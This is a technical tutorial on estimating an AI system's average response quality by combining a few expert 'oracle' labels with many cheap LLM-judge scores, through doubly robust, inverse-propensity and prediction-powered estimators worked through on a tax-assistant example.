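# Doubly robust, cross-fitted estimation of an AI policy's value from few oracle labels and many cheap scores

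## The quantity to estimate and the data available

Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method for estimating an average when most of the values are missing. In AI evaluation, the evaluator wants to know the average quality of a system's responses, and the missing values are trustworthy ratings. Each of these ratings takes up an expert's time, so only a small share of the responses get one. All of the responses get a quicker, less trustworthy rating, usually from a language model acting as a judge. The method uses the quick ratings to predict the expert rating for every response, then uses the few actual expert ratings to correct the predictions' average error. It is called doubly robust because, in large samples, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the assumed chances of getting an expert rating are right.

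Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' tax questions. The assistant's language model, prompt and settings together make up a *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into responses. Changing the prompt creates a different policy, even if the model stays the same. The company would like an experienced tax accountant to read each response and accept or reject it. That verdict is the *oracle label*, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. In other applications, the label might be a score out of 100 or whether the customer came back. The *policy value* is the average oracle label that the policy's responses would get over the *target population* of inputs, here all the questions customers ask. The *surrogate score* is a cheaper substitute for the oracle label. In this case, a second language model marks every response pass or fail.

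Having the accountant read everything would take too long. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI models' work with human experts' work in 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At an hour each, 10,000 ratings would take one accountant about five years. The same team trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

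### The running example

Suppose the company draws 10,000 customer questions at random and collects one response to each. The judge passes 60% of the responses and fails 40%. If the accountant could read every response, they would accept 90% of the passed ones and 30% of the failed ones.

| | Accountant would accept | Accountant would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
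| Judge fails | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The policy value is therefore 0.66. To keep the arithmetic simple, the 10,000 responses match the target population exactly. The company knows only the table's row totals, but it can pay for 500 oracle labels. It picks 500 responses uniformly at random, so each has a 5% chance of getting a label. If it sent the accountant only the responses that the judge failed, for example, a plain average of the labels would be badly wrong.

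We can compare ways of estimating 0.66 by imagining that the whole study is repeated many times, with new questions and a new draw of 500 each time. The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over these repeats and the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of the repeated estimates from their own mean, and its *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the rating. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that contains the true value in 95% of the repeats. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, accounts for variance but not bias.

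### Two obvious estimates

An evaluator might report the judge's pass rate, 0.60. With 10,000 responses, its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000), or about 0.005, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.61 and excludes the true value, 0.66. A million responses would narrow the interval to between 0.599 and 0.601, but the estimate would still be 0.06 too low.

The error arises because the judge's two kinds of mistake don't cancel. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge wrongly fails 1,200 good ones and wrongly passes 600 bad ones, so it undercounts good responses by 600. The judge and the accountant agree on 82% of responses, but that rate doesn't show whether the judge passes too many responses or too few. A judge that was wrong twice as often would have no bias if it wrongly passed as many responses as it wrongly failed.

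Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the bias for any pass-or-fail judge. Writing V for the policy value, their result amounts to

bias = (1 − V) × (share of bad responses passed) − V × (share of good responses failed).

In the running example, the bias is 0.34 × 0.176 − 0.66 × 0.182 = −0.06. Because the bias depends on V, it changes as the policy gets better or worse, even if the judge's two error rates stay fixed. The judge overestimates the value of poor policies and underestimates that of good ones. For a judge that passes 30% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones, Lee and colleagues find that the bias changes sign at a true value of 0.75. With the tax assistant's judge, an improvement in true value from 0.66 to 0.90 would raise the estimate from 0.60 to only about 0.75, missing more than a third of the gain.

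Biases this large, and larger, occur in practice. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge AI fixes for 500 real software problems. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of that software reviewed 296 fixes by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. The automated pass rate was about 24 percentage points above the rate at which the maintainers would have merged the fixes, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested raw judge averages on about 5,000 prompts with an oracle label for every response. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repeats.

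Raw judge averages can rank policies correctly even when they are biased, and the ranking is mostly what people want to know. A bias common to all policies doesn't change their order, and in Landesberg and Narayan's test the raw averages put about 91% of pairs of policies in the right order. But the bias can differ between policies, and then the order can be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and the whole interval, from 17.3 to 7.9 points behind, favoured Qwen. The order was reversed because the judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

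The other obvious estimate is the *labelled mean*, the plain average of the 500 oracle labels. It is unbiased because every response had the same chance of getting a label, but it is noisy. Its standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500), about 0.021, so a typical interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.70. That's too wide to show whether a new prompt has improved the assistant by two or three points, and halving the width would take 2,000 labels. The labelled mean is still much more accurate than the judge's pass rate. Measured by root mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, about 62 random labels give as accurate an estimate as the judge's 10,000 verdicts.

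### Combining them

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the same problem. Estimates have high variance if they use only the small labelled set and are biased if they use only the large judged set. The labelled mean wastes information because it ignores the judge's verdicts on both the 500 responses the accountant saw and the 9,500 they did not.

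Suppose that, by chance, the random 500 include 320 responses that the judge passed, rather than the 300 in a perfectly representative sample. Passed responses are better on the whole, so the labelled mean will tend to be too high, at around 0.684. The company can detect this imbalance because it knows that the judge passed 60% of all 10,000 responses, and it can also correct for it. Within the labelled set, the accountant accepted about nine in ten of the passed responses and three in ten of the failed ones. The company uses these two rates to predict a label for each of the 10,000 responses from the judge's verdict. It then calculates the average difference between the actual and predicted labels on the 500, actual minus predicted, and adds it to the mean prediction.

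Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, treat automatic scores as a way to reduce the cost of human ratings, whereas most earlier work used them to replace human raters. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, takes a similar approach and points out an advantage over most missing-data problems. The evaluator decides which responses get a label and so knows each one's chance of being labeled exactly, while a survey researcher has to guess why some people didn't answer.

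Because labels on randomly chosen items correct for the judge's errors, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but leaves it valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) stress-tests a related method by pushing all the judges' scores upward, making their errors strongly correlated, and reversing their reading of quality on about 8% of items. The method's error guarantees held in each case.

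The notation is as follows, where an *item* is one input together with the policy's response to it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| V | policy value, the average of Y over the target population | 0.66 |
| Y | oracle label | 1 if the accountant accepts, 0 if not |
| W | everything observed on every item, including the surrogate score | the judge's pass or fail |
| R | 1 if the item has an oracle label, 0 if not | 1 for 500 items |
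| e(W) | *label propensity*: the probability that an item with features W gets an oracle label | 0.05 for every item |
| m(W) | *surrogate predictor*: a function that predicts Y from W | 0.9 after a pass, 0.3 after a fail |
| N, n | number of items, number of labels | 10,000 and 500 |
| b = n/N | share of items with labels | 0.05 |

W can include information besides the judge's verdict, such as the response's length, the question's topic or a second judge's score. The *residual*, Y − m(W), is the prediction error on a labelled item.

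### What the oracle does and doesn't settle

The oracle is the rating that the evaluator has decided to treat as the standard. Everything above estimates the average of Y, and none of it can be used to check whether Y measures what people care about. If the accountant overrates fluent answers that get the tax law wrong, V includes that leniency, and more labels will make the estimate of V more precise without removing it. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly treat the choice of oracle as a governance question outside their method. Kim assumes that human ratings are the gold standard for some well-defined quality, and Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes.

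Raters often disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change in code. Six people scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores for nearly half of the messages differed by two or more points. He and colleagues argue that a single true rating may not exist for subjective qualities, and they use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a pooled score as the one correct answer. Sometimes the instructions cause the disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples, in tasks such as rating toxicity or helpfulness, where more than one rating is correct depending on how the rater reads the question.

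The effect of this disagreement depends on its kind. If accountants differ haphazardly, the company can define Y as the verdict of an accountant picked at random from a pool. V is then a well-defined average over accountants and questions, even though individual responses have no true rating, and the disagreement just adds scatter. But V now depends on who is in the pool, and it is harder to interpret. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' merge rates by 0.68, which gave the gap of 24 points. Without the division, the gap is 35 points. Both figures are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on whether maintainers' fussiness is treated as noise (24 points) or as part of the standard (35 points), which can't be settled statistically.

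Biases that raters share are worse, because they don't average out. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists several in human annotators, including authority bias, a tendency to favor answers that cite sources.

Many studies use a stronger model as the oracle instead of human raters. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives the usual reasons, that such experiments are easier to reproduce and scale. The choice makes good sense for testing an estimator. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 rate all of their roughly 25,000 responses, with a judge about 16 times cheaper as the surrogate, so they knew the true averages and could count how often an interval contained them. Few could afford that with human experts. But V in such a study is GPT-5's average rating, and inferring what users or experts would say from it requires a separate argument.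 *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own answers, took its oracle labels from models that were not under test. That rules out self-preference in the labels, though the authors warn that other biases may remain.

Matching human raters doesn't make two model oracles interchangeable either. HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which a grader model checks responses against a list of criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, replaced the original grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B. The new grader matched physicians' verdicts slightly better than the physicians matched one another (0.698 against 0.672 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria, and no single constant could correct the difference, so the paper compared models only under the same grader and did not compare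 its scores with published ones.

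## Which items get labelled, and why it matters

A company that draws its 500 responses uniformly at random can trust the plain average of the labels. But it may prefer to send the accountant more of the responses that the judge failed, because the judge is wrong about 30% of those and only 10% of the ones it passed. Suppose the company still pays for 500 labels, but has the accountant label 2% of the passed responses and 9.5% of the failed ones.

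| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Label propensity e(W) | 0.02 | 0.095 | |
| Labels | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Labels that say accept | 108 | 114 | 222 |
| Weight 1/e(W) | 50 | 10.53 | |
| Accepted, after weighting | 5,400 | 1,200 | 6,600 |

The labelled mean is now 222/500, or 0.444, while the true value is 0.66. Its error is more than three times that of the judge's raw pass rate, even though every rating in the average came from the accountant. More labels in the same proportions won't help. Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021) point out in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* that the labelled mean converges to E[Y | R = 1], the average among the kind of items that get labels.

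The company can undo the selection because it knows its own labelling rates. It labelled one in 50 of the passed responses, so each of those labels stands for 50 responses. Each label on a failed response stands for 1/0.095, or about 10.5. Weighted this way, the 222 acceptances stand for 6,600 out of 10,000, which gives 0.66 again. This is *inverse-propensity weighting*, and the estimator is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952:

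Horvitz–Thompson estimate = (1/N) × Σ R·Y / e(W).

### The three conditions

Weighting works because of a short chain of equalities:

E[R·Y / e(W)] = E[e(W) × E(Y | W, R = 1) / e(W)] = E[E(Y | W, R = 1)] = E[E(Y | W)] = V.

The chain holds under three conditions.

- *Positivity*: e(W) > 0 for every W that occurs in the target population. Without it, the propensities in the second expression can't cancel. Many theorems ask for a bit more, a fixed floor that e(W) never goes below.
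- *Missing at random*: among items with the same W, getting a label is unrelated to what the label would be. In symbols, P(R = 1 | W, Y) = e(W). This allows E(Y | W) to replace E(Y | W, R = 1).
- The items are a random sample from the population that V describes. Otherwise the last average is the value for some other population.

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because the labelled responses in the table above are not a random sample of all the responses. They are random only within each value of W. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the term with a school survey in which some pupils don't report their weight. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the data are missing *completely* at random, which corresponds to uniform labelling. If teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer, and the school knows everyone's age, the data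 are missing at random. If obese pupils refuse because they are embarrassed, the data fit neither description.

An evaluator can make all three conditions true by design. The company draws questions at random from those that customers ask. For each response, it computes e(W) from the recorded features, stores it, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The response goes to the accountant if the number is below e(W). Given W, labelling then depends only on the random number, which is unrelated to the quality of the tax advice. Positivity holds as long as the company never sets a propensity to zero. The stored propensity must be the actual probability that the response gets labelled, so the design fails if an employee moves interesting-looking responses to the front of the queue.

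### How the conditions fail

Many products collect ratings from users, but these can be biased as labels because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Whether an answer gets a label then depends on what the label would be. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this with about 10,000 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had rated as good. When a user's chance of responding depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate that was off by 0.2 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were up to 10 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones on the same topic, the weighted estimate was 38%, about 25 points too low. At up to 30 times, the error was 31 points. The weighting corrected each topic's share of the ratings, but the ratings within each topic still came mostly from dissatisfied users.

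Raters who skip hard items can bias a study that started out randomised. Suppose the company sends the accountant 500 responses drawn uniformly, and the accountant skips half of the ones they would have rejected, because explaining what's wrong takes too long. Of the 415 labels that come back, 80% say accept. Adjusting for the judge's verdict only brings this down to 75%, because the accountant skips bad responses both among those the judge passed and among those it failed. The recorded 5% was the chance of a response being sent to the accountant, but bad responses had a lower chance of coming back with a label. The company could insist on a verdict for everything it sends, or get a random subset of the skipped responses rated, however long that takes.

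An audit of complaints fails differently. If the accountant reads only responses that a customer complained about, every other response has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for the missing labels. The audit can show how often complaints are justified, but not the assistant's average quality. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an evaluator wants to know the error rate of an image classifier for clothes on pictures rotated by 20 degrees as well as on ordinary ones. Under the paper's assumed limit on how much the rotation could matter, labels from both kinds of picture gave the required accuracy, but labels from ordinary pictures alone did not at any budget.

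The complaints audit violates either positivity or missing at random, depending on what W contains. If the company records complaints in W, some values of W have no labels, and positivity fails. If it leaves complaints out, every value of W may have some labels, but they come from unhappy customers, so missing at random fails. In general, adding features to W makes missing at random easier to believe but positivity harder to satisfy.

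The labels may also come from a different population, such as last year's questions. Weights can sometimes fix this too. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, weight each labelled item by how common its features are in the target population divided by how common they are in the labelled one. That ratio has to be known, and the average label for a given W has to be the same in both populations, which is doubtful if the tax rules have changed. When the target is only the unlabelled items, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses the weight (1 − e)/e in place of 1/e. In the table above, each label on a passed response would then stand for 49 passed responses that the accountant didn't see.

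### Drawing the labels

There are three common ways to set the propensities. Uniform labelling gives every item the same one. Stratified labelling divides the items into groups, such as passed and failed, and draws a chosen number from each. Feature-dependent labelling gives each item its own propensity, perhaps higher where the judge is unsure. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that offers all three. Its feature-dependent sampler makes each propensity proportional to an uncertainty score, scales them so that the expected number of labels matches the budget, and passes them to the estimator. A bad uncertainty score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Estimation is more complicated if the evaluator learns the propensities from the same data, because the draws may then depend on one another (*M-estimation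 under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

The company also chooses whether to fix the number of labels or draw each item independently. With independent draws at 5%, it gets 500 labels on average, but the count varies with a standard deviation of about 22. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate divides by N whatever the count, so it rises and falls with the number of labels. If every response were acceptable and the company drew 522, the estimate would be 1.044, which is impossible for a share. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), on survey experiments, traces much of the estimator's noise to the uncontrolled sample size.

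The *Hájek* or self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Hájek estimate = [Σ R·Y / e(W)] / [Σ R / e(W)].

The denominator is an estimate of N, and it rises and falls with the numerator. The ratio is a weighted average of the labels, so it stays within their range. It has a slight bias, which *Worth Weighting?* puts on the order of one over the expected number of labels. Under uniform labelling, the ratio is the labelled mean and has no bias.

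In the running example, with independent draws at 2% and 9.5%, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of 0.053 and the Hájek estimate has one of 0.024. The Horvitz–Thompson standard error also drops to 0.024 if the company estimates the share of *rejected* responses, even though that is the same question. This follows from the variance formulas that Khan and Ugander (2021) give for the two estimators in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, for the case where the propensities are known. Each item contributes (1 − e)/e times Y² to the Horvitz–Thompson variance, and (1 − e)/e times (Y − V)² to the Hájek variance. Passed responses have the large weights, and most of them are 1s if the company counts acceptances and 0s if it counts rejections. The 0s add nothing to the Horvitz–Thompson variance. The Hájek estimate has the same precision either way. It is usually the less noisy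 estimate, though *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that this isn't always so.

Both formulas work poorly when a propensity is tiny. Khan and Ugander imagine ten items that all have Y = 1, nine with a propensity of 0.5 and one with a propensity of 0.00001. If the rare item is sampled, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate stays at 1, but nearly all of its weight is on the rare item, so if that item had Y = 0, the estimate would be close to 0.

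If the company fixes the counts at 120 passed and 380 failed responses, the two formulas give the same answer, with a standard error of 0.019. It can get almost the same precision from independent draws by replacing 0.02 and 0.095 in the weights with the shares of passed and failed responses it actually labelled.

### Why the data can't reveal the selection

Suppose the company lets its accountants pick which responses to rate, instead of choosing them at random. Of the 6,000 responses that the judge passed, the accountants rate 150, accepting 90 and rejecting 60. There are at least two possible explanations for these counts.

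| | Good responses | Bad responses | Chance of a label if good | Chance of a label if bad | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants pick at random | 3,600 | 2,400 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 90 accept, 60 reject |
| Accountants look for trouble | 5,400 | 600 | 1.7% | 10% | 90 accept, 60 reject |

The share of good responses is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, but the company would see the same data in both. Even a thousand times as much data would fit both explanations. Checking the missing-at-random assumption would require the missing labels. Mohan and Pearl show that some missing-data problems do allow a test, but only when more than one variable is partly missing, and here only Y is.

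Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, suggest comparing the features of labelled and unlabelled items, since a clear difference shows that the labelling wasn't uniform. But the comparison can't show whether selection depends on quality among items with the same features. In the table above, all 6,000 responses have the same W, so there's nothing to compare. Song and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use the study design and outside knowledge to justify assuming that selection doesn't depend on quality in this way. They also tested what happens when the assumption fails, by making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label in a set of about 46,000 housing records. Every method they tested gave biased estimates, including ordinary regression on the labelled homes, and stronger selection generally made the bias worse.

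An alternative is to assume something about how people respond. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, the number of ratings and the number of positive ratings are known for each topic, but the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users are not. Two known numbers can't determine three unknowns, so they added a rough prior belief that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. With simulated ratios of up to 10, this cut the error from 25 points to 8, but the 95% interval ran from 0.38 to 0.72. The error rose to about 13 points both when the two groups were equally likely to respond and when the ratios went up to 30, the two settings where the prior belief was furthest from the truth. For comparison, 500 randomly chosen labels would give an interval of about 0.62 to 0.70 in the running example, without any assumptions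 about how users respond.

Even a small random audit can detect a large selection effect. Suppose an accountant reads 100 passed responses drawn at random and accepts 90, while accountants who chose which responses to rate accepted 60%. The gap is about six standard errors, which rules out the possibility that they chose at random. The audit is much less useful for showing that selection was random, because it would usually miss a gap of five points. It's therefore safer to base the estimate on the audit labels, whose propensities the company knows, than to use the audit as a test and then trust the other ratings. The self-selected ratings can still go into W alongside the judge's verdict, because the company knows for every item whether someone rated it and, if so, how.

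### When labels are a tiny share of the items

The judge could score a million responses, but the accountant would still read only 500. Under uniform labelling, each response's propensity, its probability of being labelled, is then 0.0005, and it keeps falling as N grows. Any fixed lower bound on e(W) is eventually violated, so the standard positivity condition fails in the limit, and the usual theorems, in which the error shrinks like 1/√N, no longer apply.

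Zhang and colleagues allow the labelling propensities e(W) to shrink as N grows and define an effective sample size, N × a, where 1/a is the average of 1/e(W) over all items. The error then shrinks like 1/√(N × a). *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (Testa, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from averages to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients.

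Under uniform labelling, N × a is the expected number of labels, which is 500 whether the judge has scored 10,000 responses or a million. With propensities of 2% and 9.5%, the average of 1/e(W) is 34.2, so the effective sample size is 10,000/34.2, or about 292. It stays at 292 if the judge scores 100 times as many responses and both propensities are divided by 100. The effective sample size never exceeds the expected number of labels. It is only a guide to precision, which also depends on how much the labels vary within each group.

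The effective sample size can also be far smaller than the number of labels. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 questions are about inheritance tax, and the company labels each of those with probability 0.01% and each of the others with probability 5.5%. It gets about 495 labels, almost certainly none of them on inheritance tax, and the effective sample size is 10. If the company dropped inheritance tax from the analysis, V would be the assistant's quality on only the other questions. Setting a minimum propensity avoids the problem. If every item's propensity is at least half the average, the effective sample size is at least half the expected number of labels, however small the labelled share becomes.

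## The efficient influence function and the estimator built from it

Predicting every label and adding the average residual is one of several ways to combine surrogate scores with oracle labels, and it isn't obvious which is the most precise. Statisticians use the *efficient influence function* to derive the best combination and its standard error. The function also gives a limit on how precise any competing estimator can be in large samples.

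### What an influence function measures

An influence function measures how much an estimate changes when one more item of a given kind is added to the data. The simplest case is an average with no missing labels. If new items with label y are added until they make up a small share ε of the population, the average goes from V to (1 − ε)V + εy, a change of ε(y − V). The influence function of an average is therefore Y − V, as *Estimating Structural Target Functions using Machine Learning and Influence Functions* (2020) notes. In a sample of N items, each item moves the average by its influence divided by N, so the variance of the average is Var(Y)/N.

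Now suppose only 300 of the 6,000 passed responses have labels (270 accepted), along with 200 of the 4,000 failed ones (60 accepted), and that this labelled set is perfectly representative. The company weights the two acceptance rates by the sizes of the groups and gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If one more passed response arrives without a label, the passed group grows slightly, and the estimate rises by 0.24/10,001, because 0.9 is 0.24 above the average. If the accountant reads the new response and rejects it, the acceptance rate among passed responses also drops, from 270/300 to 270/301, and the lower rate applies to all 6,001 of them. The estimate then falls by about 17.7/10,001, a change more than 70 times as large as the one from the unlabelled response.

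The same two steps give the general formula. Let p(w) be the share of items with features w and m(w) their average label, so that V is the sum of p(w) × m(w). Then suppose we add a small share ε of new items with features w to the data.

1. Items with features w become more common, at the expense of all the others. This changes V by ε × (m(w) − V).
2. If the new items have labels equal to y, they also shift the average label m(w). Labelled items with features w previously made up a share p(w) × e(w) of the data, so m(w) moves by ε × (y − m(w)) / (p(w) × e(w)). In V, m(w) has weight p(w), so V moves by ε × (y − m(w)) / e(w).

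Adding the two changes and dividing by ε gives

φ = m(W) − V + (R / e(W)) × (Y − m(W)), with m(W) = E[Y | W].

Chen and colleagues prove the formula for uniform labelling using a more general argument. *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* (2021) works through the corresponding causal problem, the average outcome if everyone received a treatment, where the treated people correspond to the labelled items.

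With uniform labelling at 5%, the running example has six kinds of item.

| Item | Number out of 10,000 | Influence φ | Share of the variance of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, no label | 5,700 | 0.24 | 1% |
| Failed, no label | 3,800 | −0.36 | 2% |
| Passed, accepted | 270 | 2.24 | 5% |
| Passed, rejected | 30 | −17.76 | 33% |
| Failed, accepted | 60 | 13.64 | 39% |
| Failed, rejected | 140 | −6.36 | 20% |

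The influences average to zero. Nearly three quarters of their variance comes from the 90 responses on which the accountant overrules the judge, and only 3% comes from the 9,500 unlabelled responses.

### The estimator

Since φ averages to zero over the whole population, a natural estimate is the value of V that makes it average to zero in the data:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [ m(W) + (R / e(W)) × (Y − m(W)) ].

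The first part is the plug-in estimate, the average prediction over all items. The second part corrects it with the residuals, each weighted by one over the label propensity. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that under uniform labelling this correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average residual. Statisticians call the whole formula *augmented inverse-probability weighting*, or AIPW. Kennedy (2022) reviews in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* the general recipe of deriving a quantity's influence function and using it to correct a plug-in estimate.

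The evaluator doesn't know E[Y | W], so they use a fitted predictor instead. If the propensities are correct and the predictor is fitted on separate data, a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Suppose the 500 uniformly drawn labels include 290 passed responses, where a representative sample would have 300. The accountant accepts 261 of the 290 passed responses and 63 of the 210 failed ones, so the labelled mean is 324/500 = 0.648. The table shows the estimator with two predictors. The first uses the acceptance rates in the labelled set, which are 261/290 = 0.9 after a pass and 63/210 = 0.3 after a fail. The second is a poor predictor that the company already had, which gives 0.8 after a pass and 0.5 after a fail.

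| | Acceptance rates (0.9 and 0.3) | Poor predictor (0.8 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.660 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.680 |
| Sum of the 500 labels | 324 | 324 |
| Sum of the predictions for those 500 | 290 × 0.9 + 210 × 0.3 = 324 | 290 × 0.8 + 210 × 0.5 = 337 |
| Average residual | 0 | −13/500 = −0.026 |
| Estimate | 0.660 | 0.654 |

Each residual has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and 20/10,000 is 1/500, so the correction is the average residual over the 500 labels. The first estimate equals the true value because the two acceptance rates in this sample happen to be the true ones; in another sample they would differ slightly. The poor predictor's plug-in estimate is too high by 0.02, and the correction subtracts more than that because the labelled set contains too many failed responses and the predictor's values for those are much too high.

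When the predictor is the average label in each group, the residuals in each group sum to zero, so the correction is always zero. The estimate is then the average of the groups' acceptance rates, weighted by each group's share of all items. Pollsters call this *post-stratification* and use it when, for instance, a sample contains too few young people and the census shows how many there should be.

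*Targeted maximum likelihood* gives an equivalent answer by adjusting the predictor until its weighted residuals average zero and then taking the plug-in estimate, instead of adding a correction at the end. In the simplest version, the company would lower both of the poor predictor's values by 0.026, to 0.774 and 0.474. The plug-in estimate is then 0.6 × 0.774 + 0.4 × 0.474 = 0.654, as before. With 0/1 labels, analysts usually make the adjustment on a logistic scale, which keeps every prediction, and so the estimate, between 0 and 1, whereas the AIPW estimate can fall outside that range. Levy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describes the efficient influence function as central to both approaches.

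### The variance, and what "efficient" promises

The variance of the estimate is the variance of φ divided by N. The two parts of φ, m(W) − V and the weighted residual, are uncorrelated, because at any given W the residuals of the ideal predictor average zero. Their variances therefore add:

N × variance = Var(m(W)) + E[ Var(Y | W) / e(W) ].

In the running example, the prediction is 0.9 for 60% of responses and 0.3 for 40%, so the first term, the variance of the predictions, is 0.0864. The label's variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among passed responses and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 among failed ones, which averages 0.138. Dividing that by the labeling propensity of 0.05 gives 2.76. The total is 2.846, and the standard error is √(2.846/10,000), or 0.017. With propensities of 2% for passed responses and 9.5% for failed ones, the same formula gives 0.019, so sending the accountant more failed responses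 and fewer passed ones would have made the estimate less precise.

The two variances, 0.0864 and 0.138, add up to the label's total variance, 0.2244. The part that W can predict counts once, because the company observes W on every item, while the unpredictable part counts 20 times. A second judge whose score helped predict the accountant's verdict would move some variance from the unpredictable part to the predictable part.

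With a predictor other than E[Y | W], the variance has a third term:

N × variance = Var(E[Y | W]) + E[ Var(Y | W) / e(W) ] + E[ ((1 − e(W)) / e(W)) × (E[Y | W] − m(W))² ].

The third term is never negative, and it is zero when m(W) equals the true average label at every W where some labels are missing. So the ideal predictor gives the lowest variance of any m. For the poor predictor, the term is 19 × (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.2²) = 0.418, which raises the standard error from 0.017 to 0.018.

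This shows that the estimator is the best of its own family, but the efficiency theorem is stronger. It assumes that the items are independent draws from the target population and that the evaluator knows the propensities, and it leaves the relation between Y and W unrestricted. Under these assumptions, no *regular* estimator has a lower large-sample variance than φ gives. An estimator is regular if tiny changes in the population don't disturb its large-sample behaviour. This condition excludes estimators such as the constant 0.66, which has zero variance but is wrong unless V is 0.66. *Efficient nonparametric causal inference with missing exposure information* (2018) outlines why the family is wide enough to include the best regular estimator. The argument follows Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994). It starts with the influence function for complete data, Y − V, weights it by R/e(W), and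 then subtracts the part of the result that could be predicted from W and the labelling draw alone. That part is (R/e(W) − 1) × (m(W) − V), and subtracting it leaves φ.

The limit is specific to the choice of W, the propensities and the stated model. If the company knew for certain that the accountant accepts 90% of passed responses and 30% of failed ones, it would need no labels, and the standard error would be √(0.0864/10,000), or 0.003. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its model doesn't assume that those rates are known.

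### PPI, PPI++ and fitted curves

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, is the best-known relative of this estimator in machine learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the output of an existing model as the prediction and correct its average with labelled residuals. For the tax assistant, m would be the judge's raw verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. PPI and its successors differ mainly in their choice of m, and under uniform labelling it is easy to see what difference the choice makes. The formula becomes

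estimate = labelled mean + (average of m over all items − average of m over labelled items).

In the sample above, the judge passed 60% of all responses and 58% of the labelled ones, so the bracket is 0.02 times the gap between the predictions after a pass and after a fail. The predictions affect the estimate only through this gap, or slope.

| Estimator | Slope | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
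| Labelled mean | 0 | 0.648 | 0.021 |
| Poor predictor (0.8 and 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.654 | 0.018 |
| Acceptance rates (0.9 and 0.3), or PPI++ | 0.6 | 0.660 | 0.017 |
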